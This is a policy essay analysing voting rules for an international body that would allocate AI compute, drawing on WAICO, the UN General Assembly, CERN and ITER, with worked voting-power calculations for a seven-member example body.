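# Voting and Representation Rules for an International Body Allocating AI Compute

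## What the body would decide and how to measure control of its votes

AI compute is the specialised chips and machine time that developers need to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2, and considers another ten-thousandfold increase possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need a data centre drawing as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. Very few companies could pay for one, and most governments could not.

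Cost is one reason for states to pool compute, and another is dependence on the United States and China, which hold most of the advanced chips and the infrastructure around them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which other countries combine their machines and expertise to rely less on the two leaders. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes a version for the G7, a multinational partnership to build frontier models that would begin with one shared cluster for public-interest research. For countries much further behind, a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024. The fund would help every country reach a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing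 options for AI capacity building*.

Other proposals would have states cap compute, or at least approve its largest uses, because very capable systems could help malicious actors build cyber or biological weapons. Compute is suited to such controls because it is hard to hide and few firms make it. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

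No global body yet does either job. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, produced a plan to link existing initiatives without creating a supranational regulator. EuroHPC allocates supercomputer time within Europe, and a few draft AI agreements specify who would hold the votes in a larger body. But *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open question. Anyone drafting a voting rule for compute therefore has to borrow from organisations that allocate other resources.

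### Four decisions that can steer compute

The body's main job would be to decide whether a given project may use a given amount of compute. Its members would also have to decide who may join, what the eligibility rules are, and who runs the staff that assess applications. A government that wants to keep a rival's laboratory off the shared machines could vote against the laboratory's application, oppose the rival's membership, push for an eligibility rule requiring a security certificate that the laboratory cannot get, or help appoint a director who will find the application weak.

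Membership alone can largely determine who is eligible for compute. The ECFR plan is for "like-minded economies", which presumably excludes Chinese laboratories before the body reviews any applications.

Eligibility rules work the same way on a larger scale. Under one of Belfield's proposals, a state could import state-of-the-art chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic regulation of AI. Whoever controlled certification would control access to compute without ruling on any project. Several governments have adopted 10²⁶ FLOP as the point at which a training run attracts extra scrutiny, and Belfield expects the figure to rise. If an agreement required a vote on every run above a threshold, the committee that set the threshold would also determine how many runs came to a vote.

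Influence through the staff is the hardest kind to see. In *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) built a mathematical model of a body that finances projects. The staff look for projects, estimate their value and decide which ones to put before the members. Because the staff in the model want only to see projects approved, they recommend some weak ones that the strongest state favours for its own political reasons, knowing that its support will get them approved. The state doesn't need to instruct them. Malis and colleagues concede that real officials have other motives, and they had development lending in mind, so the model doesn't show how strong this mechanism would be in a compute body. But the mechanism also applies to any allocator whose members rely on staff to tell them which projects are worth the machine time.

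### The parts of a voting rule

A rule for any of these decisions must specify how votes are distributed, what majority passes a proposal, who sits on the deciding board, and what happens if members reach no decision. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, found a "bewildering variety" of such rules in use.

Votes may be equal, with one for each state, or weighted by what states contribute, the size of their economies, how much they use the service, or what they managed to negotiate. Rich states ask for more votes because they pay more, and poor states answer that sovereign states are equal. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, saw this dispute recur as international organisations took on more tasks. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, challenge the rich states' argument by comparison with national democracies,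 where citizens pay very different amounts of tax and still have one vote each. In practice, equal votes are more common. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, coded the founding rules of 266 organisations set up between 1944 and 2005. About 44 percent used majority voting with equal votes, 35 percent required unanimity, 18 percent used weighted votes, and a handful had no stated rule.

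The required majority can range from a simple majority, which is just over half, to unanimity. A supermajority is any threshold higher than a simple majority, such as two thirds or 85 percent. When votes are weighted, the threshold also determines who has a veto, meaning the ability to stop a decision alone. A state with 20 percent of the votes has a veto over any decision that needs more than 80 percent, even if the treaty never mentions vetoes, but not over decisions that need only a simple majority. Drafters must also specify what the percentage is measured against, because a majority of votes cast is much easier to reach than a majority of all members when many stay away. Some treaties add a second count. A double majority requires a share of the members and a share of the contributions or population, while a system of chambers requires separate majorities within defined groups of states.

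Large organisations rarely put routine business to all their members, so who sits on the board can matter more than how votes are distributed. Some states may have permanent seats, some may compete in elections, and others may belong to a constituency, a group of states with a single director who casts all their votes together. If that director supports a project, the votes of a member that opposes it still count in favour.

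Drafters easily overlook the last part, the default, which is the outcome when no decision passes. A minority able to block decisions can stop a project that needs approval to run, but if projects go ahead unless the board objects, the same minority can protect one that most members dislike. Similarly, a blocking minority can keep a cap on compute in place if the cap stands until members vote to lift it, but can end the cap by doing nothing if it lapses every year unless members renew it.

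### Strict rules, loose rules and weighted votes

Most writing on how large a majority to require goes back to Buchanan and Tullock (1962). *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* models a group that can act only when *k* members agree. Each member expects some harm from decisions that others take against its interests. This external cost, *C*(*k*), falls as *k* rises and reaches zero at unanimity, since no member will consent to its own loss. Each member also spends time and effort on reaching agreement, and this decision cost, *D*(*k*), rises with *k*. A rational member prefers the rule that minimizes *C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*).

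The decision cost climbs steeply as *k* approaches the full membership. When *k* is well below that, the others can replace a member that asks too much for its consent. Near unanimity there are no replacements, so every member can hold out for the whole gain from the agreement and has an incentive to make unreasonable demands.

One organisation should therefore use different voting rules for different kinds of decision. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a zoning board, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners before it changes the permitted use of a plot, because the change could seriously harm them. Taking away machine time that a member has already received, or capping what its own laboratories may train, seems to carry a similar risk. Allocating a week on a shared cluster to a climate model does not seem to, so it hardly justifies a rule that lets one state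 delay allocations.

Posner and Sykes, writing about states, use the term "exploitation cost" for the harm that a majority can do to those it outvotes. They think every existing voting system is unsatisfactory because it is hard to keep decisions efficient and protect members at the same time. On speed, Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports one survey in which people who work in international organisations thought that consensus rules made their organisations worse at solving problems. This is opinion, reported in a self-described rough note that its author compiled partly from conversations with language models, but it agrees with the theory.

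States also care about who joins and who complies. Unanimity encourages compliance because a government can block any decision it dislikes. Blake and Payton recall the Libyan campaign of 2011, when France wanted political control kept outside NATO and Turkey used the alliance's consensus rule to block NATO's operational planning. Simple majority lets the organisation act faster, but outvoted states have little wish to comply. For compute, this is a physical problem as well as a legal one, because the machines are in some state's territory and an outvoted host can refuse to switch them on.

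Weighted voting is the usual way to bring in states whose contributions the others cannot do without. Powerful states join more readily when their votes reflect what they contribute, but weaker members then have less reason to carry out decisions they could not really influence. Money also goes disproportionately to countries aligned with the main shareholders when votes depend on contributions, according to Druschke and Nievas's data on more than 60 organisations. They describe this as a systematic association but do not call it strictly causal. The other members may still benefit from giving the strongest state a large share of the votes. In Malis and colleagues' model, staff are reluctant to propose projects if that share is too small, and have no reason to serve anyone else if it is too large.

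Besides offering extra votes, a body can persuade a country to join by requiring unanimous decisions. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, and the others agreed to require unanimity so that it would join.

A compute body has no clear historical precedent. According to Forethought, states first accepted majority voting in the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which had narrow tasks and expert delegates, while security organisations still tend towards unanimity. A body that schedules university research on shared machines resembles a technical union. One that decides who may train the most capable AI systems in the world is much closer to a security organisation, and its members would probably want similar vetoes.

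### Who can pass and who can block

Passing power is the ability of a state or bloc (a group of states that vote together) to get a project approved. Blocking power is the ability to stop a project that others want. Agenda control is the ability to decide which projects reach a vote and in what form. A state can have a lot of one kind of power and none of another. In 2011, for example, Turkey could block NATO's plans but could not have passed a plan of its own.

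These powers are easier to measure in a hypothetical body with seven members, A to G, which supply 50, 20, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent of a compute pool. A and B are rival great powers. Each member's share of the votes equals its share of the pool, and a project passes with more than 50 percent of the votes.

A holds 50 percent of the votes, and a project needs more than 50 percent, so A cannot pass one alone. It can pass one with the support of any other member, even G, which holds only 2 percent. The six other members together also hold exactly 50 percent, so they cannot pass a project without A. A therefore has a veto, although the treaty does not grant it one.

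The Shapley–Shubik index measures each member's control of the body's votes. The calculation covers every possible order in which the members could join a coalition in favour of a project, one at a time. In each order, one member is decisive because its vote turns the coalition from losing to winning. A member's index is the share of all orders in which it is decisive.

Seven members can join in 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 orders. If A joins second or later, the members ahead of it hold at most 50 percent, which is too little, and adding A brings the total to at least 52 percent. So A is decisive in every order except the 720, one seventh of the total, in which it comes first. This gives A an index of 6/7, or 85.7 percent. In those 720 orders, the second member to join is decisive. Each of the other six members is second in 120 of them, so each has an index of 120/5,040, which is 1/42,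 or 2.4 percent.

B's extra machines give it 20 percent of the votes to G's 2 percent, but no more power, because with any combination of the other members' votes, 20 percent achieves nothing that 2 percent would not.

The result is also fragile. If one percentage point moves from A to B, so that they hold 49 and 21, A loses its veto because the other six can now pass a project together. A's index drops to 5/7, or 71.4 percent. Each other member's index doubles to 4.8 percent, even G's, though G has not gained a vote.

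The Banzhaf index measures how often a member could change the result by changing its vote, counted over all combinations of votes, regardless of order. In the original body, the six members other than A can vote yes or no in 2⁶ = 64 ways. A's vote decides the outcome in 63 of them (98.4 percent), all but the one in which every other member votes no. B's vote decides the outcome in only one of its 64 cases (1.6 percent), when A votes yes and everyone else votes no, and the same is true of C through G. These percentages do not add up to 100, so analysts often divide each member's count by the total for all members, here 69, which gives A 91.3 percent and the others 1.4 percent each.

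With equal votes and the same simple majority, any four of the seven members can pass a project. No member has a veto, and by symmetry each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/7, or 14.3 percent. A would have the same voting power as G even though A would supply half the machines.

### What the indices leave out

Both calculations treat every order or combination as equally likely, so they ignore alliances and rivalries. If G always votes with A, the pair holds 52 percent and can pass any project, so the other five have no power. If B to G commit to voting as a bloc, they hold 50 percent and A holds 50, so neither side can pass a project without the other. Each side then has an index of one half, whereas the six had a combined index of only one seventh when they voted separately. If the rivals A and B never support the same project, B cannot pass any project, because every project needs A's votes.

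Bargaining is also missing. A needs one partner and has six to choose from, so it can offer a little machine time for a vote and accept whichever member asks for the least. Each of the six is the replaceable member that Buchanan and Tullock describe. Under unanimity, G could not be replaced and could ask for a great deal in return for its consent.

Many organisations seldom hold a formal vote, but the arithmetic still matters because the chair and the members know who would win one. Malis and colleagues describe boards in which "consensus" means that the directors in favour hold enough weighted votes to carry the question. An index is therefore still informative, though it measures what the written rule would allow, not how members behave.

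The indices also do not account for threats to leave, because they treat membership as fixed. With equal votes, A has one seventh of the voting power, but the other six members know that its departure would remove half the pool. In the Malis model, members leave if the staff cannot tell good projects from bad, since that skill is part of what they pay for. But if the staff become very good at it, they can win the ordinary members' approval on merit and no longer need to please the strongest state, which may then prefer to leave. Exit clauses protect weaker states, and are more common where a majority or weighted vote can bind those states.

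Neither index measures influence over staff, because both cover only what happens once a project reaches the vote. Suppose the seven members have equal votes and the staff expect A to withhold its machines from any project it dislikes. The staff may well stop forwarding such projects, which would let A block them without casting a vote.

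## One state, one vote at the World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN General Assembly

Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love note in *Voting rights in treaties* (2024) that treaties typically give each member state one vote, often without saying so explicitly. Two bodies with equal votes dealt with AI in 2026: the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and hosts in Shanghai, and the UN General Assembly, where 193 states have one vote each. Neither allocates compute, but in both, governments without advanced chips can outvote those that have them.

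### WAICO's members and functions

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Nine more countries had signed by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Most signatories are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and they include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, listed the first 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). No EU state is on the list, nor are the United States, Japan or South Korea. WAICO therefore lacks nearly all the countries, other than China, that design advanced AI chips or make the equipment for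 producing them.

WAICO's Council takes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects a chair at its annual plenary session, taking geographical balance into account. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, points out in a commentary on the agreement that the chair's powers are undefined. The Council may also admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies. Any state may apply to join. There are no entry criteria, but the Council must approve the application.

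The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China was the first signatory to approve it, in early November, as EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). The agreement still needs one more ratification, unless a smaller signatory has ratified with less publicity.

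WAICO has no documented role in sharing compute. Its functions under Article 3, as Magliveras summarises them, are civilian only and include matching supply and demand among members, building skills, aligning rules and technical standards, and encouraging joint research and open-source software. The matching function could in principle extend to compute, but neither Magliveras nor SESEC mentions such a plan. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the main functions as standards, interoperability and open source. Khalid's newspaper column *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO* (2026) does connect the organisation with "sovereign compute access", but that is commentary. According to *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), in China Economic Review,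 Xi Jinping's pledge at the launch was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, which are useful but do not provide compute.

### Consensus first, then two thirds

If WAICO allocated compute, Article 7 would presumably govern those decisions. The Council decides by consensus where it can. If every effort at consensus fails, a draft passes with the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting, provided at least two thirds of all members attend.

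With 29 members the quorum is 20, because two thirds of 29 is 19.3. Two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 votes are enough to pass a decision if only 20 members attend and all of them vote. The table shows the same calculation, with no abstentions, for 3 members, the number of ratifications that bring the agreement into force, and for 38, the present number of signatories.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
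|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three. But 13 of 20 is only 65 percent, and one of two is only half. The lower figures would be right if one of the members present abstained, because UN practice does not count abstaining members as "present and voting." Thirteen votes out of 19 would then be enough, as would one out of one. Unless the Council adds a minimum number of yes votes to its own rules, heavy abstention could reduce the number needed much further.

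When attendance is low, fewer than half the members (14 of 29, or 18 of 38) can decide for all of them, even if no one abstains. Opponents can block a decision by voting no or by staying away, but at least ten of the 29 must stay away to prevent a quorum.

Much also depends on who may declare that consensus has failed. If the chair may, the chair has considerable control over the agenda, because he or she can keep one draft in negotiation for months and send another straight to a vote. Magliveras expects the Council to settle such matters in its rules of procedure.

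If WAICO began work with only China, Russia and one other state, China and Russia could outvote the third, since two of three votes is exactly two thirds. They could settle the rules of procedure, the budget scale and the first applications before most signatories had ratified. States that joined later would presumably need a two-thirds vote to change any of these decisions, so a signatory that cares about the rules has a reason to ratify early.

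WAICO's members will have equal votes but pay different amounts. Under Article 9, the Council sets each member's annual contribution on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, as long as the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects.

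A chip maker or a cloud company could therefore pay for much of WAICO's work without having a vote. For a body that ran shared machines, a clause like this might matter more than the voting rule, because a donor that voluntarily lent half the machines could threaten to take them back. China is already in a comparable position. It has one vote among 38, but it also hosts the headquarters and very probably has most of the technology that other members would want WAICO to match them with. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese-led standards.

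### Two votes at the General Assembly

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, over the objections of the United States. In November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and gives every UN member a vote, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The figures come from a UN press release that EconoTimes summarised in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

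The Russian draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing states together to discuss non-military AI in development. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies. Ireland, for the European Union, thought it was an attempt to steer a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly to the procedure. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against it. The countries that objected have much of the world's capacity to design AI chips and build chipmaking machines.

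The opponents lost because a simple majority of votes cast is enough in committee. Of the 136 states that voted yes or no, 58 percent voted yes. Under a two-thirds rule, the draft would have needed 91 votes, 12 more than it received. Its supporters could have reached two-thirds by persuading 12 opponents to vote yes. If they had won over only abstainers, they would have needed 35 of the 47, for a result of 114 to 57, because each added yes vote also raises the total number of votes cast.

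Some measures would still have passed under a two-thirds rule. The February vote would have cleared it easily, since the threshold would have been 80 of the 119 votes cast. A draft on trade and development, which the Second Committee approved by 134 to 3 at the same November meeting, would also have passed.

A majority of all 193 members, rather than of the votes cast, is 97. The scientific panel had that many votes, but the Russian draft did not, since only 41 percent of UN members voted for it. That was enough in the committee because so little depended on the result, but it seems too small a base for a body with binding powers over compute. Magliveras argues that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation, and a government that loses a vote on a resolution can ignore the text and keep its computing hardware. The same governments might not accept the same rule if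 the vote decided who could train a model.

### The example body under equal votes

In the seven-member example body, A supplies half the compute and G only 2 percent. If each member has one vote and a simple majority decides, any four members can pass a project. D, E, F and G together supply only 20 percent of the compute, but they could allocate all of it over the objections of A, B and C.

A two-thirds rule raises the requirement from four votes to five, because two thirds of seven is 4.7. D to G then need C's vote, and with it they can outvote A and B, who supply 70 percent. A and B would need a third member to block a project. They are rivals and may seldom vote together, and when they don't, each needs two other members to block one.

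Seven members can vote yes or no in 128 ways. The project passes in 64 of them under a simple majority, but in only 29 under a two-thirds majority. The two-thirds rule therefore blocks many more projects, but it gives no extra protection to the member with the most at stake, because a supermajority with equal votes protects minorities of states regardless of what they supply.

Under WAICO's version of the rule, a boycott could make a project easier to pass. With seven members, the quorum is five. If A and B boycotted a meeting in protest, C to G would still form a quorum, and the number of votes needed would drop from five to four. D to G could then pass a project over C's objection, which they could not do if all seven members voted. If C abstained, E, F and G could outvote D by three to one and allocate machines of which they supply 12 percent. Drafters can prevent this by requiring two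 thirds of all members, but every absence would then count as a vote against.

### Buying votes and recruiting voters

One reply is that A doesn't need extra votes because it can trade compute for them. In the example body, A could offer to double the compute of E, F and G in exchange for their support. A would give up 12 of its 50 points and have four votes out of seven. B could break the deal by offering G slightly more, and A would then turn to D or raise its offer. The small members would benefit as long as A and B competed for their votes.

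There is evidence that aid buys votes at the UN. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) analyzes different types of aid using data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. It concludes that American aid bought votes, mainly through grants and general budget support, which recipient governments can use most freely. It finds no comparable pattern for aid from other G7 donors. Vote buying is hard to distinguish from friendship in any such study, since governments also give more aid to countries that already agree with them. But American aid also rises for countries during their temporary terms on the Security Council, and friendship would not explain that timing.

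The best-known accusations of vote buying concern the International Whaling Commission, where each member has one vote and changing the catch limits takes three quarters of the votes cast. Japan, which wanted commercial whaling to resume, gave aid to small Caribbean and Pacific states that joined the Commission and voted with Japan. In 2001 a Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, told an Australian broadcaster that Japan had no military power to use and relied on diplomacy and development aid instead. Japan's government denied buying votes. Some of the island states also had fishing interests of their own, so their votes alone don't prove that Japan bought them.

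In 2006 Japan's side passed a declaration, by 33 votes to 32 with one abstention, that the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. Lifting the moratorium would have required 49 of those 65 votes, so it stayed in place. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

A supermajority rule makes approvals more expensive to buy and blocking cheaper. Under simple majority in the example body, A must win over three other members either to pass a project or to block one. Under two thirds, it needs four to pass a project but only two to block one. A great power worried mainly about a rival's training run may therefore do better to buy blocking votes.

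The whaling dispute also showed that a government can bring new voters into a body with open membership. Landlocked countries joined on both sides, including Mongolia, which sided with Japan, and Slovakia, which sided against it. If seven states friendly to A but with no chips joined the example body, A and its friends would have eight of 14 votes, a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, A would need 11 recruits, for 12 of 18 votes. WAICO's Council must approve applicants, which gives existing members a defence, but that defence weakens with each friend A gets in.

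Bought votes are a poor substitute for a veto. A has to keep paying for them, B can outbid it, and a change of government in a small country can suddenly end the arrangement. A supplier that cares intensely about one or two decisions is therefore unlikely to rely on bought votes for its security.

### A voice for states without chips

The case for equal votes is strongest for countries that would have no votes under a formula based on supply. Most governments have no advanced AI chips to contribute, but systems trained elsewhere will affect their labour markets and security. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this argument at WAICO's launch, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Cuba similarly called in the Second Committee in November for developing countries to have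 a meaningful role in setting the rules for AI.

Giving each state an equal vote is only roughly fair, though. Dominica, a WAICO signatory with fewer than 100,000 people, has the same vote there as China, which has about 1.4 billion. A vote is also of limited use to a government that cannot afford to prepare for the meeting. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because poorer countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the next UN dialogue on AI. To make equal votes meaningful, a compute body would have to pay for delegates and technical advice, which would cost little compared with the machines.

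The opposing risk is that the suppliers stay out. Suppose the majority in the example body voted to divide machine time equally. A would supply 50 percent of the pool and receive 14.3 percent, so it would do better to leave. The other six would then each get 8.3 of the remaining 50 percentage points, a bad bargain for B, which supplies 20. Once B had left, C would supply 10 and receive 6. D, E and F would have the same reason to leave in turn, until only G remained with its 2 percent.

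Actual states would not leave so quickly. A single large cluster can train models that seven small ones cannot, so the pool may be worth more to A than the machines it contributes. Equal votes also need not produce equal shares, because the smaller members can foresee how the sequence ends and may let A keep most of its own machine time so that it stays. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has lasted for decades with equal votes and unequal payments, but no member supplies close to half of its resources.

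We can't tell from WAICO's membership how serious the risk is, because the United States, which is outside, would probably have stayed out of a Chinese-led organisation under any voting rule. Stanciuc reports that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Such rivalry would trouble a compute body too, and a great power that disliked the body's decisions could carry on outside it, as the United States has done over deep-sea mining. With equal votes, A would have little influence inside the body to weigh against that option, only one vote in seven and any others it could buy.

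## CERN and ITER: equal and weighted votes over shared research machines

Like the members of a large physics laboratory, states in a compute pool would pay very different amounts for machines they own together. CERN, which runs accelerators near Geneva, has given its member states equal votes since 1954. ITER, a fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France, weights votes by contribution. After 2022 both had to decide what to do about Russia.

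### Equal votes and a financial majority at CERN

CERN has 25 member states, each with one vote in its governing Council. Under CERN's scale of contributions for 2026, Germany pays 20.4 percent of the budget, the United Kingdom 15.1, France 13.0, Italy 9.6 and Spain 7.0, while Estonia pays 0.2 percent. The 13 smallest payers form a majority of the Council but together pay only 12.5 percent of the budget.

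CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) sets the normal rule as a simple majority of the members voting. Larger decisions need two thirds of all members, which is 17 of 25, so abstentions and absences count against a proposal. The rules of procedure from CERN (2023) also list these majorities. The table shows them beside a second test that applies in the Finance Committee, where every member state has a seat.

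| Decision | Members needed | Contributions needed in the Finance Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a member; amending the Convention | All 25 | None |
| Appointing the Director-General; cooperation agreements; observer status | 17 of 25 | None |
| Scale of contributions | 17 of 25 | 51 percent of the total |
| Project outside the medium-term plan | 17 of 25 | 70 percent of the share of members present, and 51 percent of the total |
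| Annual budget | Two thirds of members voting | Same as above |
| Medium-term plan | Simple majority of members voting | Same as above |

The requirements in the right-hand column come from the committee's terms of reference, in CERN (2022), and turn these votes into double majorities. According to an early draft resolution from CERN, the reason was that financial decisions should have satisfactory support measured by contributions. CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* would have extended the double majority to most of the committee's other business, but only until the Large Hadron Collider was complete. The collider first ran in 2008. The committee's 51 percent test was still in force in June 2026, when it applied to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

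With every member present, Germany alone cannot block a budget in the committee, but it can with any one of the United Kingdom, France or Italy, since each of those pairs pays more than 30 percent. Abstentions count as votes against. The 51 percent test for a new scale of contributions is much easier to meet. Germany, the United Kingdom and France together pay 48.5 percent, just too little to block one.

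Formally, the committee can only delay a proposal, because it makes recommendations and the Council then decides by equal votes. If the committee withholds a recommendation that a proposal needs, the Council discusses the proposal and sends it back. If the committee withholds it a second time, the Council may vote anyway. Seventeen members who together pay less than 23 percent of the budget could then, in theory, approve a project that the eight largest payers oppose. The draft resolution noted that the Council had never contradicted the committee in practice, and called for this to continue.

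A compute body could make the financial test binding. Suppose the example body required the support of five of its seven members and 70 percent of contributions. A would have a veto, because the other members together contribute less than 70 percent. A would also need four partners, but any four would be enough, since even D to G would bring the total to exactly 70 percent. A would be decisive whenever it was the fifth or later member to join a coalition, so its Shapley–Shubik index would be 3/7, or 42.9 percent, and each other member's would be 9.5 percent. A's index is 85.7 percent under weighted votes and 14.3 percent under equal votes, so this rule falls between the two.

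### Paying only for chosen programmes

A CERN member that loses a vote on a programme can also decline to join it. Each state chooses which of the laboratory's programmes to join and pays only for those, though it must take part in at least one of the basic ones. In 1968 the United Kingdom declined to join the next big accelerator, and it joined only at the end of 1970.

At CERN, a member state can generally vote on a programme's affairs only if it has joined that programme or the matter directly affects another programme it has joined. Where the CERN Convention requires the approval of two thirds of all members on a matter relating to a programme, it also requires the approval of two thirds of the programme's participants. A compute body could treat each cluster as a programme, so that a state that had paid nothing towards a cluster could not vote on its ordinary running. Each state that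 had paid would have one vote, regardless of the amount.

CERN's research board, under the Director-General, decides which experiments get time on a machine, on the advice of scientific committees. Member governments don't vote on these decisions but influence them, mainly by approving programmes and choosing the Director-General. Nine of the 25 members can block a candidate for that post by withholding their votes. The four largest contributors provide 58 percent of the budget but cannot block a candidate without support from other members.

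The President of the Council prepares the agenda in consultation with the Director-General. A government that wants a formal proposal prepared must ask at least a month ahead, though a majority may add or delete items when the meeting opens. Members can amend a proposal, but an amendment needs a seconder and the same majority as the proposal. So a majority can get a question onto the agenda fairly easily, but a single government depends on the President or on finding allies.

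### Weighted votes and unanimity at ITER

ITER's members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Forethought puts Europe's vote share at 45.6 percent and each other member's at 9.1 percent, a ratio of almost exactly five to one, in line with their contributions.

The ITER Council's rules of procedure govern ordinary votes. With these weights, a simple majority would let Europe pass a proposal with any one partner, while the other six could pass one without Europe. Europe's Shapley–Shubik index would be 5/7, the same as A's in the example body after A's share fell from 50 to 49 percent. Under a two-thirds rule, Europe would need three partners but would gain a veto.

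However, many of ITER's most important decisions need unanimity. Forethought's list includes the budget, changes to cost sharing, the choice of Director-General, new members, amendments, the rules of procedure and the weighted voting system. Europe's extra votes give it no advantage on these decisions. The United States, China and Russia each pay about one eleventh of ITER's costs, and each can block its budget.

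CERN gives its members equal votes but counts their contributions when the Finance Committee considers the budget, which protects the large contributors as a group. ITER, by contrast, weights its members' votes but ignores the weights when its Council considers the budget, which protects each contributor separately.

ITER's method would be dangerous for a compute pool that needed a new budget every year, because even G could hold out for more each time. ITER's members may find this risk easier to bear because they mostly contribute parts they build at home and need one another's parts to finish the reactor.

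### Russia after 2022

Russia, which was never a member of CERN, had observer status and a cooperation agreement, signed in 2019, under which its institutes took part in experiments. On 8 March 2022 the CERN Council, which then had 23 members, passed a resolution suspending Russia's observer status and barring new collaborations. According to CERN (2022), the resolution needed a majority of two thirds of all members, or 16 votes.

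Ending the existing agreement was harder. CERN's cooperation agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives notice, as CERN (2023) explained when it announced that those with Russia and Belarus would end. According to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), which relied on anonymous sources, 17 members voted in a secret ballot in December 2023 to end cooperation, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The agreement would have continued if two of the 17 had also abstained.

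The decision also hurt CERN. Russia had helped to pay for the Large Hadron Collider, and CERN's managers had told the members that 55 of the Russian and Belarusian scientists were "mission critical" to running it. A two-thirds majority of states accepted that loss, and Russia had no vote to cast against the decision.

Six months later the same threshold preserved CERN's agreement with another partner, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is formally an international organisation, but its critics regard it as effectively Russian. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records only that the Council decided not to terminate the agreement. Thirteen of the 23 members had voted to terminate it, three fewer than necessary, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), a report first published by the outlet T-invariant. Swissinfo's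 *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* adds that many states abstained and that only Hungary clearly opposed termination. T-invariant's sources said that an earlier attempt, in March 2024, had failed because Germany abstained. Germany's contribution gave its vote no extra weight, but the margin was so narrow that one abstention decided the result.

The Dubna agreement's automatic renewal mattered as much as the voting threshold. If the agreement had expired unless two thirds of the members voted to renew it, the 13 opponents could have ended it, because at most ten states would have voted for renewal. A compute body would also have to choose between automatic renewal and automatic expiry whenever it gave an outside laboratory access for a fixed period.

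A full member of CERN is harder to exclude than a partner. Two thirds of the members may expel a state that fails to fulfil its obligations under the Convention, but it is not obvious that invading another country would count as such a failure. The rule on arrears is clearer, since a state automatically loses its vote once it owes more than two years' contributions.

Russia is a member of ITER with its own veto, and the other members could not amend the agreement to remove it without its consent. *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Russia still had a role there in September 2026 despite EU sanctions. The voting rule is probably only part of the reason, because Russia also makes components for the reactor and shipped one of the giant magnet coils from St Petersburg in late 2022. China and India might not have agreed to an expulsion either.

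The two cases are therefore a poor test of equal votes against weighted ones. But they suggest that a great power worried about losing access to shared compute should care less about how many votes it has than about being a full member under rules that require unanimity to change the membership terms. Its rivals would then have to accept that they could not remove it, even during a war.

### CERN's conditions and AI compute

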